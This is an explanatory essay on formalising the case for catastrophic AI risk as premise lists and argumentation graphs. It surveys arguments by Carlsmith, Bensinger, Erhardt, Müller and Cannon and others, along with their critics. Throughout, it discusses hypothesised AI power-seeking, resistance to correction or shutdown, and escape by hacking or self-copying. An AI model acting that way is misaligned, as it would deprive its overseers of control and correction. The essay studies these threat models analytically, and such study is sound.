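# Can the case for catastrophic AI risk be formalized as an argument map?

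## What is an argument map, and why would anyone want one for AI risk?

An argument map is a diagram or structured text that shows which claims support or attack which others. Lawyers, philosophers and teachers of critical thinking draw such maps for disputes that are too complicated to keep in one's head, and the dispute over AI risk is one of them. For decades, some researchers have argued that advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity (the catastrophe case). Critics have replied with dozens of objections, many of which have little to do with one another. Whether an argument map, or a more mathematical version of one, could represent the whole dispute depends partly on what kind of argument the catastrophe case is.

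### The parts of an argument

In logic, an argument consists of premises and a conclusion that they support. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, the premise is that heavy rain is forecast, and the conclusion is that you should take an umbrella to work.

In the argument "the forecast is for heavy rain, so you should take an umbrella", the premise could be true and the conclusion false, since you may not be going outdoors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes that combination impossible. Adding the claim "if the forecast is for heavy rain, you should take an umbrella" makes the argument valid. This claim is an implicit premise, one that the argument needs but the speaker left out. Valid arguments can have absurd premises, so logicians call an argument "sound" only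 if it is valid and all its premises are true.

Most people who mention the forecast mean that rain is likely, not that it is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) contrasts deduction with inductive arguments, which reason from observed cases to new ones and give their conclusions some support, but never the maximum. Adding a premise can weaken an inductive argument, but it can't make a valid deductive argument invalid. For example, if we learn that the forecaster has been wrong all week, the forecast gives us less reason to expect rain.

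Premises also differ in how they combine. "The forecast is for rain" and "you will be walking to work" support the conclusion jointly, and neither is much of a reason alone. A black sky is a separate reason that would count even without a forecast.

Argumentation theorists distinguish three ways to object to the argument for carrying an umbrella. Undermining means denying the premise, for example because the forecast was yesterday's. Rebutting means denying the conclusion on separate grounds, for example because you often leave umbrellas on the train and should wear a raincoat instead. Undercutting means denying that the conclusion follows from the premise, for example because you are working from home and won't need an umbrella even if it rains. Undermining and undercutting remove one support for the conclusion but leave open whether it is true. A rebuttal gives a reason to think the conclusion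 is false without identifying the mistake in the argument. If the argument is valid and its conclusion is false, at least one premise must also be false.

The kind of attack an objection makes depends partly on how someone wrote the argument. If the argument includes "you will be walking to work" as a premise, the person working from home is denying a premise. The same issue comes up in the AI case.

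People have drawn arguments as diagrams for more than a century. After finishing a treatise on evidence in 1904, the American jurist John Henry Wigmore devised charts for legal cases, with shapes for facts, claims, explanations and refutations and lines for the reasoning between them. Lawyers had mostly forgotten the charts by the 1960s, but scholars of evidence later revived them. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided everyday arguments into six parts: a claim, the data behind it, a "warrant" (the general rule that justifies the step from data to claim), backing for the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably", and the conditions under which the claim fails. In the 1970s the design theorist Horst Rittel developed a scheme that organizes a discussion into issues, positions on them and arguments for and against, and the program Compendium implemented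 it. In 2001 Chris Reed and Glenn Rowe at the University of Dundee built Araucaria, a program in which users highlight passages of a text and connect them in a diagram. Debategraph, founded in 2008, lets many people build a map together on the web, and the White House has used it. Robert Horn's large printed maps of the debate over whether computers can think are also argument maps.

### The catastrophe case and its critics

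*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the main version of the catastrophe case in five steps. It is hard to specify exactly what people want an AI to do, so an AI may end up with goals that its makers did not intend. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to keep itself running, gather resources and prevent changes to that goal, because these make it more likely to achieve the goal (this is called instrumental convergence). An AI that can improve its own design may do so repeatedly and become far more capable than any human. When its makers notice that something is wrong and try to correct it or shut it down, it is likely to resist. By then it would be so much better than they are at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses that they could not regain control. People could also cause a catastrophe by misusing AI, for instance to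 make pathogens, but the argument about misaligned AI is more prominent.

Critics have attacked nearly every part of this argument, as well as several claims it doesn't make. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, raise three objections. Defenders often argue that because natural selection favoured reproduction but produced creatures that love ice cream, training an AI will also produce desires that nobody chose. The three reply that selection acts only on the genome, which holds little of what is in a brain, while gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training) acts directly on all of the network's parameters. They say this makes training more like a person's learning, and a person's upbringing predicts their values fairly well. Second, they argue that AIs will pass through a long middle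 period in which they can sometimes resist control but cannot take over the world, and that engineers will find and fix faults in that period, as they did with cars and planes. Third, they object that the theory makes no testable predictions about any system short of superintelligence.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also calls the case untestable, and says it contradicts itself because the AI it describes could destroy the world but is dim enough to follow a rule blindly. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks Andreessen's reasoning into numbered premises. One premise, which it marks as implicit, is that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary and so need extraordinary proof. A defender of the case would probably want to challenge that premise first.

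Other objections are of another kind altogether. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and others say that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI does now. *against doom and pause ai* endorses the view that people believe in doom because it is a compelling meme, more than because of any particular argument. And *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post that sorts dozens of objections under five heads, has one head for people who think an AI takeover would be a good thing. (Under the other four, superintelligence is not coming, or it could not take over, or it would not want to, or people will solve the problem in time.)

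These objections are hard to add up because they bear on the case in different ways. The point about evolution removes one support from one step, while the point about a long middle period, if it is right, defeats the whole case. Untestability affects how confident anyone should be, but an untestable claim can still be true. Someone could agree with Gebru that talk of catastrophe is a distraction and still expect extinction. People who would welcome a takeover may accept the whole prediction.

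Even people who give similar estimates of the risk can have different reasons. The *Taxonomy* cites a British poll in which some respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 percent. Of these, 34 percent thought AI would be unable to defeat humanity, 35 percent thought it would not want to, and 61 percent, the largest share, thought something else would destroy civilization first. With so many reasons to weigh, reaching a view can take a long time. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes setting aside a few weeks to do so and needing several months.

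### Chalmers asks for premises

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical source for the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the intellectual range of a human) will lead to ruin. He wanted it "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the catastrophe case, pointed him to lists of considerations. Chalmers replied, "lots of relevant considerations there but no clear central chain of reasoning" (quoted in Erhardt 2023, *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*). Erhardt thought the two had partly talked past each other.

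Others have made the same complaint as Chalmers. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* makes it about Yudkowsky's best-known list, and in late 2025 Barnett and colleagues still wrote that there was "no standard argument to respond to". They responded instead to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a standard argument.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up the request and half declined it. People's actual reason for expecting ruin, Bensinger (2023) wrote in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, is "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence". Which observations carried the most weight differs from person to person, and people often find it hard to say. Bensinger then supplied five premises anyway, so that readers could say which one they wanted to dig into.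 They concern AI that can reason about all the hard sciences at a human level, and the first three describe what happens by default, without breakthroughs in alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) or, for the third, in global coordination:

1. Such an AI, if it understands its situation and does not value human survival as an end, will want to kill all humans if it can.
2. Such an AI will not value human survival as an end.
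3. Developers will soon scale such AIs up to the point where they could kill everyone.
4. If there will very likely be no such breakthroughs before this kind of AI arrives, then premises 1 to 3 make it very likely that early AIs of this kind will kill all humans.
5. There will very likely be no such breakthroughs before then.

Premise 4 uses the umbrella trick of writing the step from premises to conclusion as its own numbered premise, so that anyone who doubts the step can deny that premise. Bensinger expected people to deny it because three "strong defaults" may not add up to "very likely", and he had two replies ready. He could switch to a probabilistic argument, or he could stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. The stipulation rescues premise 4 but makes premises 1 to 3 harder to establish, so the critic's doubt now applies to them.

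Chalmers's request is a good one, because a critic with a list of premises can see what there is to deny and what denying it would achieve. Erhardt's own attempt has sixteen numbered lines, including both premises and interim conclusions. Line 14 is that natural selection failed to give humans the goal it selected for; line 15 is that gradient descent resembles natural selection; line 16 is the conclusion that gradient descent is unreliable at giving an AI its goals. Barnett and colleagues' objection about evolution denies line 15. The list doesn't settle whether they are right, but if they are, line 16 loses its support, and so does the later conclusion that AI will most likely have goals hostile to human values. Erhardt also mentions having further arguments that gradient descent is unreliable, so a defender would have to produce those next.

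Bensinger also has a point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that everyday reasoning mostly does not follow deductive rules has been gaining ground. A belief that rests on many separate supports looks more fragile than it is when rewritten as a chain of steps. A critic refutes one step and thinks the matter is settled, and the believer, who had a dozen other reasons, looks evasive for turning to them.

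But if the evidence that matters varies from one believer to another, and believers struggle to say what it was, a critic cannot find the mistake, if there is one. Chalmers and Bensinger also seem to have been talking about different things. Chalmers wanted the best statement of the argument, while Bensinger was describing how people came to believe its conclusion, and these need not match. Bensinger's point counts against deductive lists, but not against every kind of formal structure. Joseph Carlsmith already gives up the demand for proof by assigning probabilities to his premises, and a Bayesian network (a graph of uncertain claims with a table of probabilities for each) can represent many lines of evidence at once.

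### Four tests for a formalization

Lists, graphs and probability models can all go wrong, and not in the same places. Four questions bring out most of the differences.

1. Can it state the case without losing what matters? Putting prose into standard form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, means discarding digressions, turning rhetorical questions into statements, clarifying vague claims and adding what the author left unsaid. Somebody has to make each of those choices. Bensinger's five premises are about human survival, although the claim Bensinger considers more important is that AI would create nothing else of value in humanity's place. Survival seemed easier for a wide audience to care about. A reader of the bare list would never know.

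2. Does every objection find a place? The point about evolution has an exact address in Erhardt's sixteen lines. The point about a long middle period does not, because none of the lines concerns what engineers might notice and repair along the way. The distraction objection fits nowhere in an argument about what AI will do, and needs a map with a different conclusion, about what people should discuss or fund. It does repay the trouble of writing it out. Swoboda and colleagues list the effects that the talk of extinction supposedly has, such as more investment in AI, and check them separately. Funding for generative AI had indeed grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction was the cause, and think ChatGPT a simpler explanation.

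3. Does it show what follows when a premise changes? A valid list gives a blunt answer: without the premise, that argument no longer supports the conclusion at all. It gives no measure of how much a partial doubt should count. Bensinger's premise 5 shows the trouble. A single breakthrough in alignment could make it false, yet Bensinger says outright that the premise is stronger than the conclusion requires, because a breakthrough might not be enough to avert catastrophe. The formal argument would fail and the belief behind it might hardly move.

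4. Do people who disagree accept and use it? Swoboda and colleagues attribute their reconstructed premises to nobody in particular. That lets them build a tidier argument, and it also lets any critic disown it. On the other side, Bensinger posted the five premises without waiting for colleagues to endorse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a broader doubt, that in many real-life situations arguing may not reliably bring people to consensus or even improve their beliefs. Nobody can check this by inspecting a map, however good it is. The evidence has to come from people on both sides trying to use one.

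## Can the case be written as premises and a conclusion?

Philosophers have written the catastrophe case as a list of premises, in anywhere from two to sixteen lines. Making such an argument valid is easy, as the umbrella example showed. It is harder to find premises that are strong enough to yield the conclusion and that people still have good reason to believe.

### Three versions of the argument

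Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern "APS" systems, which are AIs with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion (advanced capability). They make and carry out plans using a model of the world (agentic planning). And that model shows fairly accurately what power over people would do for them (strategic awareness). Slightly shortened, the premises are:

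1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Building APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they meet, will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs that lead them to seek power in unintended ways, with a high impact (say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total).
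5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith states each premise, and assigns its probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. If we treat the later premises as plain if-then claims, the argument is valid. Premise 1 and "if 1, then 2" imply 2, then 1, 2 and "if 1 and 2, then 3" imply 3, and so on until the conclusion that a catastrophe occurs.

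Denying one premise stops the argument, but it doesn't show that people are safe. Even if premise 3 is false because alignment turns out to be fairly easy, a careless company might still skip it and deploy a misaligned AI. Carlsmith says the six premises are only one version of the worry.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the premises to sort objections. People who think the technology won't be feasible by 2070 deny premise 1. Some philosophers deny premise 6, for example because our descendants might suffer, or because wiser beings might replace us. Thorstad's own objection concerns a claim that isn't on the list. The usual support for premises 3 and 4 is instrumental convergence, and Thorstad points out that this can mean at least three things:

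- Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's conclusion depends on the last of these, but the usual arguments mostly support the first. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. Misalignment alone isn't enough to get from the first claim to the last. An AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but presumably harmless.

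Defenders answer that a badly specified goal can go very wrong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an AI with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible, which gives everybody tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad described this plan to the language model GPT-4o and got a reply that rejected it for sensible moral reasons. That is weak evidence, since a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict what an AI would do if it had the power. But Thorstad's point about structure doesn't depend on this reply. The six premises rest on a strong implicit premise about how far AIs would go, and someone could reject that premise while accepting nearly everything else in Carlsmith's account.

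The sixteen lines of Erhardt's *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* include some of the reasoning that Carlsmith leaves to the surrounding prose. They form four small arguments about an AI's utility function, which is a measure of how much it values each outcome:

- Lines 1 to 3: a powerful AI will move the world towards whatever its utility function favours, so if alignment fails, the world will become hostile to human values.
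- Lines 4 to 9: most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, so an unreliable way of giving an AI one will most likely give it a hostile one. Gradient descent is unreliable, and developers will use it.
- Lines 10 to 13 support the claim that most utility functions are hostile, on the grounds that they compete for limited resources.
- Lines 14 to 16 support the claim that gradient descent is unreliable by comparing it to natural selection.

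Erhardt warns that not every step is deductively valid. Line 6 follows from lines 4 and 5, because line 5 is the claim that if line 4 is true, so is line 6. But line 13 doesn't follow from line 12, because two goals can compete for resources without being hostile, as a city's roads and schools do. Lines 14 to 16 are an argument from analogy, but gradient descent could resemble natural selection in many ways and still be more reliable.

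Line 5 makes a valid step possible, but it is the most doubtful premise. An unreliable process can miss its target and still land near it, as a poor archer usually does, rather than picking at random from all possible outcomes. If gradient descent misses in the same way, an AI could end up with goals close to human values, and the share of possible goals that are hostile would hardly matter.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) use only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. ("Destroy" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.) The argument is valid, so if humanity survives, at least one premise is false. They describe four ways a premise could be false, which they call survival stories. Premise 1 fails if the science proves too hard (a technical plateau)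 or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). Premise 2 fails if the AIs' goals keep them from destroying humanity (alignment) or if people can reliably detect and disable the ones that would (oversight). The method also works on arguments with more premises. Cappelen and colleagues note that negating a premise in an argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung also produces a survival story.

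Each story has its own difficulty. The whole world would have to agree to a ban, even though everyone has something to gain from advanced AI. Oversight would have to become more and more reliable as AIs became more powerful. A technical plateau would have to last a few thousand years, so a shortage of training data that held AI back for some decades would not count as one.

The three think their approach shifts the burden of proof, because sceptics now have to explain how humanity will survive instead of criticising an account of how it will be destroyed. This seems only partly right. Someone who is nearly certain of survival ought to have some idea of where the argument fails, but could divide that confidence among the four survival stories without being sure of any one of them. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) puts the burden back on the three, arguing that they never substantiate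 the claim that extremely powerful AIs would come into destructive conflict with humanity.

The same objection can have a different address in each version, and sometimes it has none:

| Objection | Carlsmith | Erhardt | Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will never be powerful enough | Premise 1 | No line | Premise 1 (technical plateau) |
| Governments will ban it | Premise 4 | Line 7, if the ban covers training | Premise 1 (cultural plateau) |
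| Its goals will be benign | Premise 3 or 4 | Line 5 or 8 | Premise 2 (alignment) |
| People will catch and disable it | Premise 5 | Line 1, at a stretch | Premise 2 (oversight) |
| The end of humanity would not be bad | Premise 6 | No line | No line |

A ban makes Carlsmith's premise 4 false, because nobody deploys the systems. Premise 2 can still be true, because incentives to build something can stay strong after it becomes illegal.

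### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

An argument can seem valid because a word changes its meaning partway through. The bank lends money, and the heron is standing on the bank, so the heron is standing on a lender. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that something similar happens in the standard argument about AI, which they reconstruct as follows:

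1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated).
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Premise 1 is about general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding the means to a given end. Chess computers, for example, vary greatly in skill but have the same goal. If the premises use different senses of "intelligence", the conclusion does not follow.

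The natural repair is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon try both. If it means general intelligence, premise 2 looks false, or at least needs new arguments. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone whose parents taught them to care only about paperclips could come to doubt that this was worthwhile, and an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything should be able to do the same.

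Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it considers only the board. To be dangerous, a Go program would have to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon think that this ability to step outside the task belongs to general intelligence. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle. An AI that can step back far enough to think of robbing a bank could presumably also consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go.

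Müller and Cannon also consider two premises that a defender could add. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. This would save the orthogonality thesis, but defenders would have to state this premise and argue for it. The second is that an AI might know what is right and have no motivation to do it, in which case the argument no longer depends on the orthogonality thesis. They conclude that there is not yet a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They add that they could be wrong, and that highly capable instrumental AI could still do a great deal of damage.

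Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström can't think of any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal. A superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, but reflection would rarely change them. For example, an AI that exists to make paperclips might consider whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and until it switches, that standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. The exceptions are bargains, such as a stronger AI offering it many paperclips for changing its goal and threatening to destroy every paperclip if it refuses.

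Häggström finds it ambiguous to ask why the AI's thinking would stop short of ethics. A superintelligent Go player can consider whether killing all humans is bad, but it may not conclude that killing them is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", that conclusion is false, and greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims.

That answer works only if there is no objective sense of "bad" that would motivate the AI. Häggström calls the alternative the "Moral Realism Tall Order", which combines three disputed philosophical views: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. If all three are right, most of the reply fails. Häggström doubts that they are, but admits that it was somewhat circular to assume that stable final goals are possible. Even if the Tall Order is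 true, objective morality might not favour human survival. And since the conclusion is only that there is a risk, it's enough that the Tall Order might be false.

Müller and Cannon also discussed their paper with readers of the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. One reader said that most people who worry about AI believe it could get out of control, not that it definitely would. Müller and Cannon called this point important and allowed that the argument might not need the stronger claim. A reader who believes in objective moral truths granted that an AI could discover them, but asked why that would change its behaviour, since the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not ethical beliefs. Another reader pointed out that humans have general intelligence, yet Hitler and the mathematician Andrew Wiles pursued very different goals for years.

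One proposed counterexample to Müller and Cannon's argument was AIXI-tl, a mathematically defined agent whose goal never changes and which would be superintelligent if anyone had enough computing power to run it. The counterexample fails because Müller and Cannon are asking about systems that can reason about their goals, and AIXI-tl cannot.

The authors also rewrote their reconstruction during the exchange. The first premise is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk. The second premise is that there is such a prospect, and the conclusion is that there is an existential risk. This version is valid, and the earlier worry about two meanings becomes a worry about whether one AI could have all three properties.

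The charge of invalidity is easy to avoid, but looking for the flaw revealed an implicit premise that an AI clever enough to plan around its makers will not, through that same cleverness, come to adopt goals that spare them. Häggström's defence needs this to be at least possibly true. Neither side says much about another gap, which is that a dangerous goal isn't likely just because an intelligent AI *can* have any goal. The two premises therefore show at most that a catastrophe is possible. To judge whether to worry, a reader needs something more like Carlsmith's premises 3 to 5.

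Philosophers still disagree about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and thinks the current state of AI research gives additional reasons to expect this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation of intelligence from values unrealistic, because the two evolved together and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may well be true of animals, but Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, and an AI need not have an animal's evolutionary history.

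### Objections as numbered arguments

Critics' arguments can go into the same form, and Swoboda and colleagues put three of them there. The argument from human frailty starts from the thought that the danger lies in reckless, ignorant or malicious people more than in AI itself. In brief, it has five steps and a conclusion:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
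2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as an AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to do so. The argument is valid, and writing it out shows that most of the controversy is in step 5. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which frailties matter most. They also find a problem in step 1 that resembles the one about "intelligence". Suppose several groups of researchers work separately, none of them doing anything wrong, and their results become dangerous in combination. If no frailty was involved, step 1 is false. If failing to coordinate is a frailty, then so is the cause of any other harm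 from technology, and step 1 is true but doesn't help identify what to fix.

They conclude that the argument contains an important truth, since reducing ordinary human failings would reduce many serious risks, but that it doesn't justify neglecting the extreme scenarios. Even if the argument were sound, it wouldn't refute the case for catastrophic AI risk, because its conclusion is about how to spend resources.

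The checkpoints argument applies directly to the catastrophe case. Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, people would have several chances to stop it: they could refuse to build it, keep it away from weapons and other resources, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues think people are unlikely to stop it once it exists, since it could hack its way to resources or copy itself to other machines. They find stopping it earlier more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. The written-out argument also has a gap, because people who have an opportunity to intervene may not take it.

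Still, the reply about hacking and copying assumes an AI already far beyond human ability, so it doesn't address Barnett and colleagues' point about a long middle period. Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction and find its claims largely unsupported.

### Ten arguments, and what they share

All these reconstructions treat the catastrophe case as a single argument. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024), by Katja Grace and two colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, has ten, most of them with between two and four premises:

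1. Competent AI agents with goals at odds with human welfare will gain the power to achieve them.
2. Humans dominate other species through superior abilities, and AI will be like a new species with abilities superior to ours.
3. People will hand most decisions to AIs because AIs make them better, and so lose control of the future.
4. AI will make events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices.
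5. AI will give some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic.
6. AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands.
7. Nobody understands the mechanisms inside AI systems, so powerful ones may have catastrophic side effects.
8. AI will intensify competition that harms everyone involved.
9. AI will have very large impacts, and large impacts tend to bring large risks.
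10. The people best placed to judge often give catastrophe a substantial probability.

Carlsmith's premises mostly spell out the first of these. Refuting those premises by showing that alignment is easy would barely weaken the fifth and sixth arguments, because people can do terrible things with an AI that does exactly what they want.

The ten arguments overlap, though, so they don't amount to ten separate reasons for alarm. AI Impacts warns that they often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. The first three all assume AIs that are much more capable than people, so a technical plateau below that level would defeat all three. The tenth relies on the opinions of experts who have presumably heard some of the other nine, so it may not be independent of them.

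Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first three arguments has a 20 percent chance of being right. If they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If they depend on the same premise and are all right or all wrong together, the chance is still 20 percent. Objections overlap too. AI Impacts objects to both the first and third arguments on the grounds that companies are more competent than any individual and haven't taken over the world.

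A premise list shows which premise each objection denies, and people can also use it to organize the evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, with some changes of wording. For example, Carlsmith's premise 3 compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system. The corresponding claim in the review is that some capable AIs will develop misaligned goals, which is easier to look for examples of.

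But the list leaves out the evidence. Premise 4 reads the same whether fifty experiments support it or none do. The list also doesn't show which premises depend on the same fact, and it doesn't change when somebody answers an objection. After Müller and Cannon's charge and Häggström's reply, the standard argument still has the same two premises and the same conclusion, so a newcomer who read only those three lines would not know that anyone had disputed them.

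## Can a graph of attacks show which objections stand?

An abstract argumentation framework keeps a record of objections and replies. Each argument is a point, and arrows run from it to the arguments it attacks. When somebody answers an objection, the map gains a point and an arrow, and the verdict on the other arguments can change. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, introduced these frameworks, along with rules for deciding which arguments a reasonable person could accept together. (This is the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, not Leonard Dung, who wrote about the orthogonality thesis.)

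Dung wanted to make precise the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". In his opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. One complains that the other's government doesn't recognise hers, and he replies that hers doesn't recognise his either. These two arguments attack each other, so neither person is ahead. She then adds that his government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it, and she wins if the conversation stops there.

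### Which arguments can stand together?

Formally, a framework is a set of arguments and a set of ordered pairs, where the pair (X, Y) means that X attacks Y. What the arguments are about plays no part in the calculation. Dung's main definitions are:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
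- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

To find the grounded extension of a finite framework, start with the empty set and find everything it defends, which is every argument that nothing attacks. Then find everything that this new set defends, and continue until the set stops growing. The same procedure in terms of verdicts is:

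1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers you have all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and leave the remaining arguments undecided.

In the quarrel about negotiations, nothing attacks the argument about terrorism, so we accept it and reject his reply, which it attacks. That leaves no accepted argument against her original complaint, so we accept that too.

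A cautious person would use the grounded extension, while someone willing to take sides could use a preferred extension. For example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests he wasn't. These two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty, but each argument alone is a preferred extension. Dung proved that a finite framework with no loops of attacks has exactly one preferred extension, which is also the grounded one, so the choice between them can matter only when there is a loop.

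### A small map of the AI dispute

Nobody seems to have published a framework of the whole catastrophe case with its extensions worked out. A fragment of one could contain these five arguments:

- A: Misaligned AI will probably cause a catastrophe.
- B: People can correct AI systems as they fail. (Attacks A.)
- C: Capable systems will resist correction. (Attacks B.)
- D: People design AI, so it has no drive to resist. (Attacks C and E.)
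- E: Such drives emerge from training, whether or not anyone designs them. (Attacks D.)

Every argument here has an attacker, so the procedure has nowhere to start and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions. In {A, C, E}, E attacks D and so defends both itself and C, and C defends A by attacking B. In {B, D}, D defends itself against E and defends B against C. Anyone who switches from D to E must also switch from B to A, which makes the choice between D and E a crux, a claim such that changing your mind about it would change your mind about the conclusion. (Design against emergence is also the division that *Why They Disagree* found behind opposing views of existential risk.)

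Now suppose someone adds F, which attacks D on the grounds that designers choose the training procedure but gradient descent sets the parameters, so designing an AI doesn't determine its drives. Nothing attacks F, so we accept it and reject D. Only D attacked C and E, so we accept them too. C attacks B, so we reject B and accept A. The grounded extension is now {A, C, E, F}, which is also the only preferred extension.

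A critic could reply with G, which attacks C. It is Barnett and colleagues' point that engineers will remove the tendency to resist during a long middle period. Here is what happens to A as the map grows:

| Arguments on the map | Grounded extension | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | Accepted |
| A, B | {B} | Rejected |
| A to C | {A, C} | Accepted |
| A to D | {B, D} | Rejected |
| A to E | Empty | Undecided |
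| A to F | {A, C, E, F} | Accepted |
| A to G | {B, E, F, G} | Rejected |

The verdict changes in every row. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) uses the pattern behind these changes to generate logic puzzles for language models. When separate chains of attacks lead to an argument, it is acceptable only if every chain has an even number of arrows. Adding one argument to the end of a chain can therefore reverse the result, however many arguments are already on the map.

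In the last row, E and F are still in the extension, so a person can agree that drives emerge from training and still reject A. Adding G moved the dispute from D against E to whether G can be answered, a change that a list of premises would not have shown.

But people's views probably shouldn't change the way the table does. F settles everything only because nobody has attacked it yet, which may be because it is a very good argument or because the mapmaker stopped adding objections. A careless remark would have the same effect if nobody had attacked it. B also doesn't completely contradict A. A person might think that correction will work seven times in ten and still be very worried about the other three, but an arrow can't represent that. And rejecting A doesn't affect the arguments about misuse.

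### Support, strength and values

In Dung's framework, the only way to help an argument is to attack its attackers. Suppose an experiment finds that AI systems trained for harmless tasks try to avoid being shut down. This finding is evidence for E, but it can go on the map only if someone rewrites it as an attack on D. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes bipolar frameworks, which add a second kind of arrow for support. An arrow could then run directly from the finding to E.

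The mapmaker still has to decide what a support arrow means. If it means that E needs the experiment, refuting the experiment defeats E. If it means that the experiment is enough to establish E, anyone who accepts the experiment must accept E, but after a refutation E depends on whatever else supports it. Scientific evidence usually just makes a claim more likely, without being necessary or sufficient for it.

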